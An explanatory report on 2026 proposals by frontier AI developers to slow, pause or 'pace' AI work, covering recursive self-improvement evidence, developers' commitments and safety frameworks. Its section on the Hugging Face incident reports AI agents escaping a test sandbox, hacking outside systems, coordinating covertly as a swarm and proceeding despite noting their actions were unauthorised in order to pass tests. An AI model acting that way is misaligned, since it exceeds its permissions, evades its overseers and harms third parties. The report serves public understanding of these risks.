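# Slowing or pausing frontier AI: what developers have offered and what they ask of governments

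## What does it mean to slow or pause frontier AI work?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. For several years, people outside these companies have argued that the models are improving faster than anyone is learning to control them, and that the developers should slow the work down or pause parts of it. Until 2026, the developers mostly carried on regardless. That year, some of them began to make the same argument, usually adding that their rivals would have to slow down too.

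Proposals to slow or pause frontier AI work differ in which work would stop, who would stop it and on what terms. In a headline, "pausing AI" can mean either a pause on releasing new chatbots or a pause on training the models behind them, which are very different measures.

### The stages of the work

Developers begin work on a new model with research experiments, in which staff train small models, try out changes and keep what helps. They then carry out the large training run, which uses a great deal of computing power. In this run, the model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, then practises tasks through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. Next, employees test the model and use it internally, often to work on the code and experiments for the next model. Finally, the company releases the model to the public.

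A developer can stop at one of these points and carry on at the others. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it to the public because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic's researchers were already using it. In a March poll of 130 research staff, reported in Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the median guess was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos as they would have with no AI. Withholding the model kept a dangerous tool from the public but did not slow Anthropic's research.

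### Slowdown, pause and pacing

A slowdown deliberately reduces the rate at which AI capabilities advance while work continues. For example, a developer could spend three extra months checking each model before starting on the next. A pause is a temporary stop to a defined kind of work, such as training models above a set capability. The definition matters because any work outside it continues.

Developers have used the word "pacing" since July 2026 to mean holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The petition urges the US government to back an international framework that could throttle AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says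 that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He means that companies take adequate time to align their models (to get them to pursue what their makers intend) and to safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. The definition needs outside evaluators because "adequate time" is a matter of judgment, unlike whether a training run has stopped, and the company is not the obvious choice to make that judgment.

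Pauses also differ in who acts. In a unilateral pause, one developer stops regardless of what the others do, as OpenAI did when it halted some of its training after a security failure in July 2026. In a conditional commitment, a developer promises to act only if other developers verifiably do the same. Anthropic made such a commitment in June 2026. In a coordinated pause, several developers stop together on shared terms. A government can also order a stop whether or not the developers agree. The March 2023 open letter that brought the idea of a pause to wide notice called for a coordinated one, with a government-ordered pause as the fallback.

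### From outside critics to the developers

That letter was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to limit how fast the computing power behind new models grows, and the letter argued that "that point is now."

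Of the stages above, the Future of Life Institute's open letter sought to halt only the large training run. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it was not asking for a stop to all AI research, or to the use of systems already on the market. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. No developer observed the pause, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported that Silicon Valley did not heed the call.

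Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the day could not act coherently as agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps on their own) and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He believes studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later models, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but a weaker one about the letter's other requests, such as new regulators, a system of audits and a way to track large pools of computing power, because none of these had to wait for better models.

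The institute's next big campaign, a statement of 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Unlike the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, the prohibition has no end date, and its conditions might never be met. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed the statement, denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The signatories range from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and the institute now counts more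 than 134,000 of them.

The leaders of frontier companies came to support slowing or pausing AI work for their own reasons. Amodei's two reasons are that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that a group of OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026.

### AI that builds AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, and to the later work of Eliezer Yudkowsky. OpenAI called it potentially dangerous in December 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) noted. In June 2026, Anthropic added internal numbers from its own work, but said that it had not reached full recursive self-improvement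 and that reaching it was not inevitable.

As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This was the figure most newspapers picked up. Anthropic thinks it is an undercount if anything, because its method for attributing code has gaps and no human typed some of the remaining code either.

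In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. The fourfold gain from the staff poll is probably too high as well, because developers tend to overrate how much AI helps them.

For the third, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible, while a fixed set of tests checks that the results are still correct. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These results are useful for comparing models with each other and with the human on the same task. They do not mean that Anthropic trains its models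 52 times faster, because the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

In all of that work, somebody else set the goal. There is less evidence on how well models choose goals, which is harder to measure. Anthropic selected 129 moments because one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path at that point. It showed Claude only what came before, asked it for a next step, and had another copy of Claude judge whether that step was better than the researcher's. The judge preferred the best model's step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's step only about 20% of the time.

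Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful, which falls short of "a great leap". He has a point, and Anthropic partly concedes it. He also doubted that Anthropic sincerely wanted to slow down. The company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier, and claiming that its product may soon build its own successor is good advertising.

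In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided better evidence after spending months with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the difference. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the result is harder to attribute to wishful thinking or marketing. But other outsiders can't check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help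 competitors.

The acceleration is also easy to miss from outside. Mowshowitz quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who points out that the companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones, and that the acceleration is visible only when those models are counted. This makes a pause harder to design, because the work that most needs watching happens while companies use the models internally, before release.

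### How fast is fast?

METR also produces the best-known measure of the pace across the industry, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Evaluators pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each task takes. They then run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long the model can run unattended. The models are usually several times faster than the people.

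According to Anthropic, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could handle tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Anthropic puts the doubling time at roughly four months, which is an eightfold rise in a year, compared with a little over threefold under the older trend of doubling every seven months. In a November 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Under the faster trend, a pause of fixed length spans more progress than it used to. At a doubling every four months, the six months that the 2023 letter asked for would span nearly a threefold rise in the length of task a model can do.

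*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) changed how the calculation treats uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's internal records of real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

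I̶t seems likely that both the trend and Naam's objection are right.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most work inside a company. Its November update included messier tasks, and models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models tried to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Anthropic's data also show fast progress on checkable work and slow progress on judgement. It is still an open question whether progress on checkable work is enough to drive recursive self-improvement without progress on judgement.

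### The Hugging Face incident

A security failure at OpenAI also changed minds. In July 2026 the company was testing several of its models' hacking abilities in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The models escaped, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. They also reached an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, and *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

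The models were trying to pass the test, and no person had told them to attack anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents looked for answers on other companies' systems, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many already had the answer they needed but kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

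The damage was small, and OpenAI says that none of its own customers' data was affected, but the agents' behaviour alarmed people. Agents that should have worked separately found a way to leave each other messages, divided up the work and began to describe themselves as a swarm. Some wrote in their reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised, but went ahead anyway. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the rest. Staff had seen early signs in late May but did not understand them, and the monitoring that would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in was not running on these tests.

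A pause on public release would not have applied to the model mainly responsible for the incident, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Reduced safeguards may partly explain what happened. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and controls that surround its public product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. But Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

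OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that keeping safeguards ahead of the risks would include "pacing capabilities when needed". Amodei connected the incident to his worry about speed. He fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though he presents this as a guess. Employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition shared the concern and wrote that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

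## What have AI developers said they would do?

In June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic held that one company slowing down alone would achieve little. Since then, the leaders of several frontier developers have spoken publicly about the pace of their own work. Newspapers have mostly reported their statements as agreement to slow down, but the wording is often weaker. In a few statements a company says what it will do, while in the rest it says what it expects it would do, supports someone else's idea, or asks rivals and governments to act.

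### Anthropic's offer in June

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that alignment research and the rest of society could catch up. Its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would help build the systems that a credible pause needs. These would let each developer check that the others had really stopped, so that nobody could get ahead in secret. If such systems existed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that "other developers at or near the frontier also did so in a verifiable manner".

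Anthropic wrote "expect" rather than "will", so it would not be breaking a promise if it acted differently, although people usually treat this as a conditional commitment. The offer also has two conditions. The first is a working system of verification, which nobody had built. The second is that other developers near the frontier also stop, which Anthropic does not control, and a single holdout would free it to continue. Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would have to include well-resourced labs in several countries. Even if OpenAI and Google both stopped training and let inspectors into their data centres, Anthropic could carry on and cite a Chinese developer that had not stopped.

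Even if both conditions held, most of the terms would be undecided. Anthropic said it would slow down or pause, but slowing down could be a much smaller commitment than pausing. It did not say how long this would last, what work would stop, or how close to the frontier a rival must be to count. The company knows about some of these gaps, because it says a credible agreement has to settle, among other things, what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

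Anthropic promised outright to study the problem. It said the institute would do research with others, bring together policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies "in the coming months", and publish the results. It also said the institute would "take actions" towards a credible pause, but Chan and O'Brien (2026) noted in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* that Anthropic gave no further detail.

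Anthropic said that slowing down would probably be a good thing if it could be done effectively, but it did not propose a pause or a date for one. Some coverage overstated this offer. Fortune (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause".

Outlook Business reported several reactions to the proposal. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, accused Anthropic of racing ahead while asking the government to save everyone from it. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, thought Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take" because it would help the coming share sale. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, was more sympathetic and said the proposal was less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently.

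Marcus may be right. A promise to stop once everyone else has provably stopped requires nothing of Anthropic until they do, so the offer is weak evidence of what Anthropic wants. It could still be useful, because if every frontier developer made the same offer and meant it, none would be refusing to stop in order to get ahead, and the remaining problem would be how to check that they had all stopped. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took much the same position earlier in the year, when he said he would support a pause if everyone agreed to one.

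In a policy report published the day before Anthropic's essay, OpenAI argued instead that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules, as Chan and O'Brien also reported. This is a respectable view about who should have power, but it also gives a company a reason to continue at full speed until a law requires otherwise.

### Warnings in early September

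By September, after the Hugging Face incident, some OpenAI leaders sounded less willing to wait. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published an essay, "An Alien Mind". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He also called the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd".

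Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, which makes his statement remarkable, but he was giving his own opinion and promised nothing on OpenAI's behalf. The phrase "for much longer" also leaves room for some more scaling at maximum speed. OpenAI showed no sign of having slowed down. Three days before the essay, it released GPT-6 Astra, with major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. On the day of the essay, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Two days later, it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

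Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in a personal essay that a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". He meant AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks with no human in charge. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for telling the public about serious incidents.

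Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

### Amodei's three steps

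On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Anthropic had talked in June about slowing down or pausing, but Amodei argued only for pacing, which by his definition lets training continue. He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order.

In the first step, every frontier developer would host embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how well its models are aligned, examining the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step "unilaterally" and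 called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

The second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". This is the step that would require the companies to slow down. Amodei did not commit Anthropic to any rate. He said that the step needs the whole industry to coordinate, and that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without help from governments.

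In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the levels of agreement Amodei had in mind. He thought the most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival governments to test models for dangerous abilities before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

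Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. The comparison understates how hard the limit would be to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but Anthropic had pointed out in June that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

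Anthropic's one commitment was to let outside evaluators check whether it keeps its promises. This would not directly slow development, and Amodei had not promised any particular pace for them to check. He calls the evaluators the key to verifying any later promise, which is fair, since rivals would have little reason to believe a company that only vouched for itself. But readers of the headlines could easily have thought that Anthropic had agreed to slow down.

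### The replies from other companies

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied the same day, "Dario is right." Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and added that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman called the evaluators a great idea, said OpenAI would do the same and promised to share more soon. A few days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he expected the shift towards safety to have downsides but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

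Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted three chief executives as calling for a global slowdown. Including Musk is generous, because his three-word statement made no promise about what xAI would do. Altman promised to match Anthropic on evaluators but did not set a pace for OpenAI.

Altman also said that he would welcome a federal framework of safety standards, but that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News. This differed from OpenAI's position in June, when it wanted governments to decide. It also differed from the position of Amodei, who wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Altman gave up the lack of a law or waiver as an excuse for inaction on safety, but a company can do more safety work without delaying the training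 of its next model.

OpenAI also said it was putting off its stock market listing for the year while it continued its safety efforts, a decision with a more obvious downside for the company. Anthropic went public in November.

Other companies were divided over calls for a coordinated slowdown, the Associated Press reported on 16 September in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Two weeks later, a wider group of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

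Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that signed, and the chipmaker Nvidia attended the White House meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at the meeting that the companies had agreed to multiple layers of auditing and controls, and stressed that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

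A developer could pass every audit, report honestly to its board and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow, so signing the accord is weak evidence that Meta or Google would accept a slower pace. Amodei was more hopeful, and later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

### Anthropic's waiting period

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a new statement, within hours of each other. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely.

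This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June, when it wanted the world to have the option of a pause and expected to join one if its rivals did. Amodei may have meant only that no such pause is on offer, though "undesirable" goes further than "infeasible". His first reason would be much weaker against a verified pause that included China, because no authoritarian state could use the pause to get ahead, but his other two would be just as strong. If Amodei thinks a pause would be a mistake even with everyone taking part, the June offer means less than it seemed to.

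Amodei added in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This is the broadest statement anyone at Anthropic has made about the company's own conduct, and it applies regardless of what rivals do. But Anthropic would first have to reject the premise of its whole business, and Amodei named no evidence that would lead it to do so.

Amodei's other promises were smaller and easier to check. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei called the rule an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help develop their successors.

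Anthropic's rule restricts its newest model for 14 days, which is not long. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and it attributed the gap to competition and pressure from investors. Models' time horizons now double about every four months, so 14 days is roughly a ninth of a doubling period, while 60 to 90 days would be half to three-quarters of one. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model, so Anthropic gives up only two weeks of the newest model's advantage over it. Amodei said that the company may lengthen the restriction over time, and because the rule specifies a number of days, outsiders can notice whether it does.

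Anthropic had also delayed pre-training, the first part of the large training run for its next model, from November until at least January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models too (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei described these actions as first steps towards following the law he would like Congress to pass. They are voluntary, and Anthropic can drop them until they are formalised, which Amodei hoped to do over time.

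### OpenAI's ceiling

OpenAI's statement the same day was about a different kind of limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman told employees about three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The article predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how difficult pacing is, and that getting every frontier developer to agree on how to do it would be even harder.

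In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman, and Altman proposed two principles for shared standards. The first is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each new capability threshold, a defined level of ability. Altman explained in a separate post, which Landymore (2026) quotes in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as people themselves became more capable.

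Amodei mainly wants time to align the models properly. Altman and Brockman think alignment might not be enough. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Lotz notes reports that some Anthropic employees had also come to believe humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, an idea Amodei rejected.

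Anthropic proposes a limit on how fast AI advances, while OpenAI proposes a limit on how capable it becomes. A company could keep to one limit and ignore the other. OpenAI could train new models as fast as it liked, provided they stayed below the capability limit and its safeguards held up. Anthropic could observe a speed limit for years and still end up with AI far beyond anyone's understanding. An agreement between the two companies would probably have to include both limits, unless one company gave way.

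A limit on AI progress also requires a way to measure that progress. According to Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions. Downes, who writes about learning technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

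He is right about the present. Altman and Brockman also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and a limit that the company raises whenever it feels more confident would not restrain development much. It could restrain development more if an outside body set the first limit and decided when to raise it, which the call for shared standards would allow.

The two men also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Like Amodei's promise to stop, this commitment doesn't depend on what rivals do. It would also leave the company to judge whether its own plans would give up that control, unless the shared standards gave that job to someone else.

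| Who | Date (2026) | What they said | Kind | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Before September | Would support a pause | Endorsement | Everyone agrees to it |
| Anthropic | 4 June | Would slow down or temporarily pause | Expectation | Verification systems exist, and others at or near the frontier verifiably do the same |
| Anthropic | 4 June | Will research verification and hold discussions | Commitment | None |
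| Pachocki | 6 September | No lab can responsibly scale at maximum speed for much longer | Endorsement of a slower pace, as a personal view | None |
| Amodei | 12 September | Anthropic will take in embedded evaluators | Commitment | None |
| Amodei | 12 September | Companies in democracies should agree on standards and limits on the rate of progress | Request | Industry-wide coordination, with government support for some of it |
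| Amodei | 12 September | Democracies should seek agreement with authoritarian governments | Request | As far as possible, given the difficulty of verification |
| Altman | 12 September | Developers need to pace the frontier | Endorsement | None |
| Altman | 12 September | OpenAI will match Anthropic on evaluators | Commitment | None |
| Musk | 12 September | "Dario is right" | Endorsement | None |
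| Six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | 29 September | Will have internal controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary commitment | None |
| Amodei | 30 November | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Commitment, as an experiment | The model advances the frontier |
| Amodei | 30 November | Anthropic will extend its training delay | Commitment | Progress on safety and security by January does not satisfy the company |
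| Amodei | 30 November | Anthropic would stop building AI | Commitment | It comes to believe that it cannot build AI safely |
| Altman and Brockman | 30 November | Developers should share limits on how far AI surpasses people | Request | Limits rise with confidence in safety and with human abilities |
| Altman and Brockman | 30 November | Would rather never build superintelligence | Commitment | Building it would mean giving up human control |

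## What do their safety frameworks say about stopping?

Amodei and Altman made their November promises in essays, but most frontier developers had already published formal safety frameworks, which tie levels of model capability to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI. Anthropic's original policy included a promise to pause, which the company removed in February 2026, about three months before it wrote that the world should have the option to pause.

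### How a safety framework works

A developer first names a capability threshold, above which a model would be dangerous without stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. The developer then runs evaluations to test whether a model is at or near the threshold. If it might be, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. It also guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without safeguards.

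If the safeguards are not ready, the developer has to wait. Halting training could hurt a company far more than delaying a release, because the company could lose its place at the frontier rather than just some sales.

Anthropic switched on its stricter weapons safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. It did not have to pause, because the safeguards were ready. In a February post on its revised policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the old policy with pushing it to build better classifiers. So a framework can probably get a company to build safeguards sooner, but this episode doesn't show whether it can get a company to stop.

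The evaluations worked less well. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company cannot argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

### Anthropic's original promise

In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. That month's edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards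 that keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception, which Williams and Freund describe in a footnote. The first version of its framework let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. A careless rival is far more likely than an extreme emergency, so from October 2024 the promise to pause already depended on what other companies did.

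Anthropic also changed some of its requirements as they came due. In 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days late and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 into effect, it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the model.

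These explanations are reasonable, and the changes were small. But the company both set the requirements and decided when they were too strict, and it had not yet faced a requirement that was expensive to meet.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's rewritten policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic used the same argument in June against unilateral slowdowns.

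Anthropic had other reasons too. Its case for asking other companies and governments to act was weak because the evaluations were ambiguous, and governments had moved slowly anyway. Some of the safeguards for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND describes its highest grade of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

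Williams and Freund add that if crossing a threshold means a very costly safeguard or a pause, the company has an incentive to conclude that it has not crossed the threshold. This seems to be the most serious objection to the old policy, since a pause rule is useless if nobody ever admits that it applies. But one could also solve the problem by keeping the pause and letting somebody else decide whether the company has crossed the threshold.

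The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most at the threshold for automated AI research, the point at which AI dramatically accelerates the development of AI. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold be able to argue strongly that not even a state-backed group could cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing its models. This would probably require security good enough to stop most state-level theft. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of its AI development and have AI search them for trouble, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish what it finds. It wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

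In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to be more open. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report, which assesses the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. By April it had met two of these goals. One was to launch the security research projects, which is much easier than securing a model against a foreign government.

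Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether work can proceed. If their case rests largely on the claim that other companies' models already impose similar risks, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. The policy does not forbid Anthropic from going ahead in a dangerous race.

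Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification adds little. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, and version 3.3 mostly revised one of the weapons thresholds. Version 3.4, effective on 8 July, narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. It also required Anthropic to show the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to everyone with regular clearance. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

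### The commitments that depend on rivals

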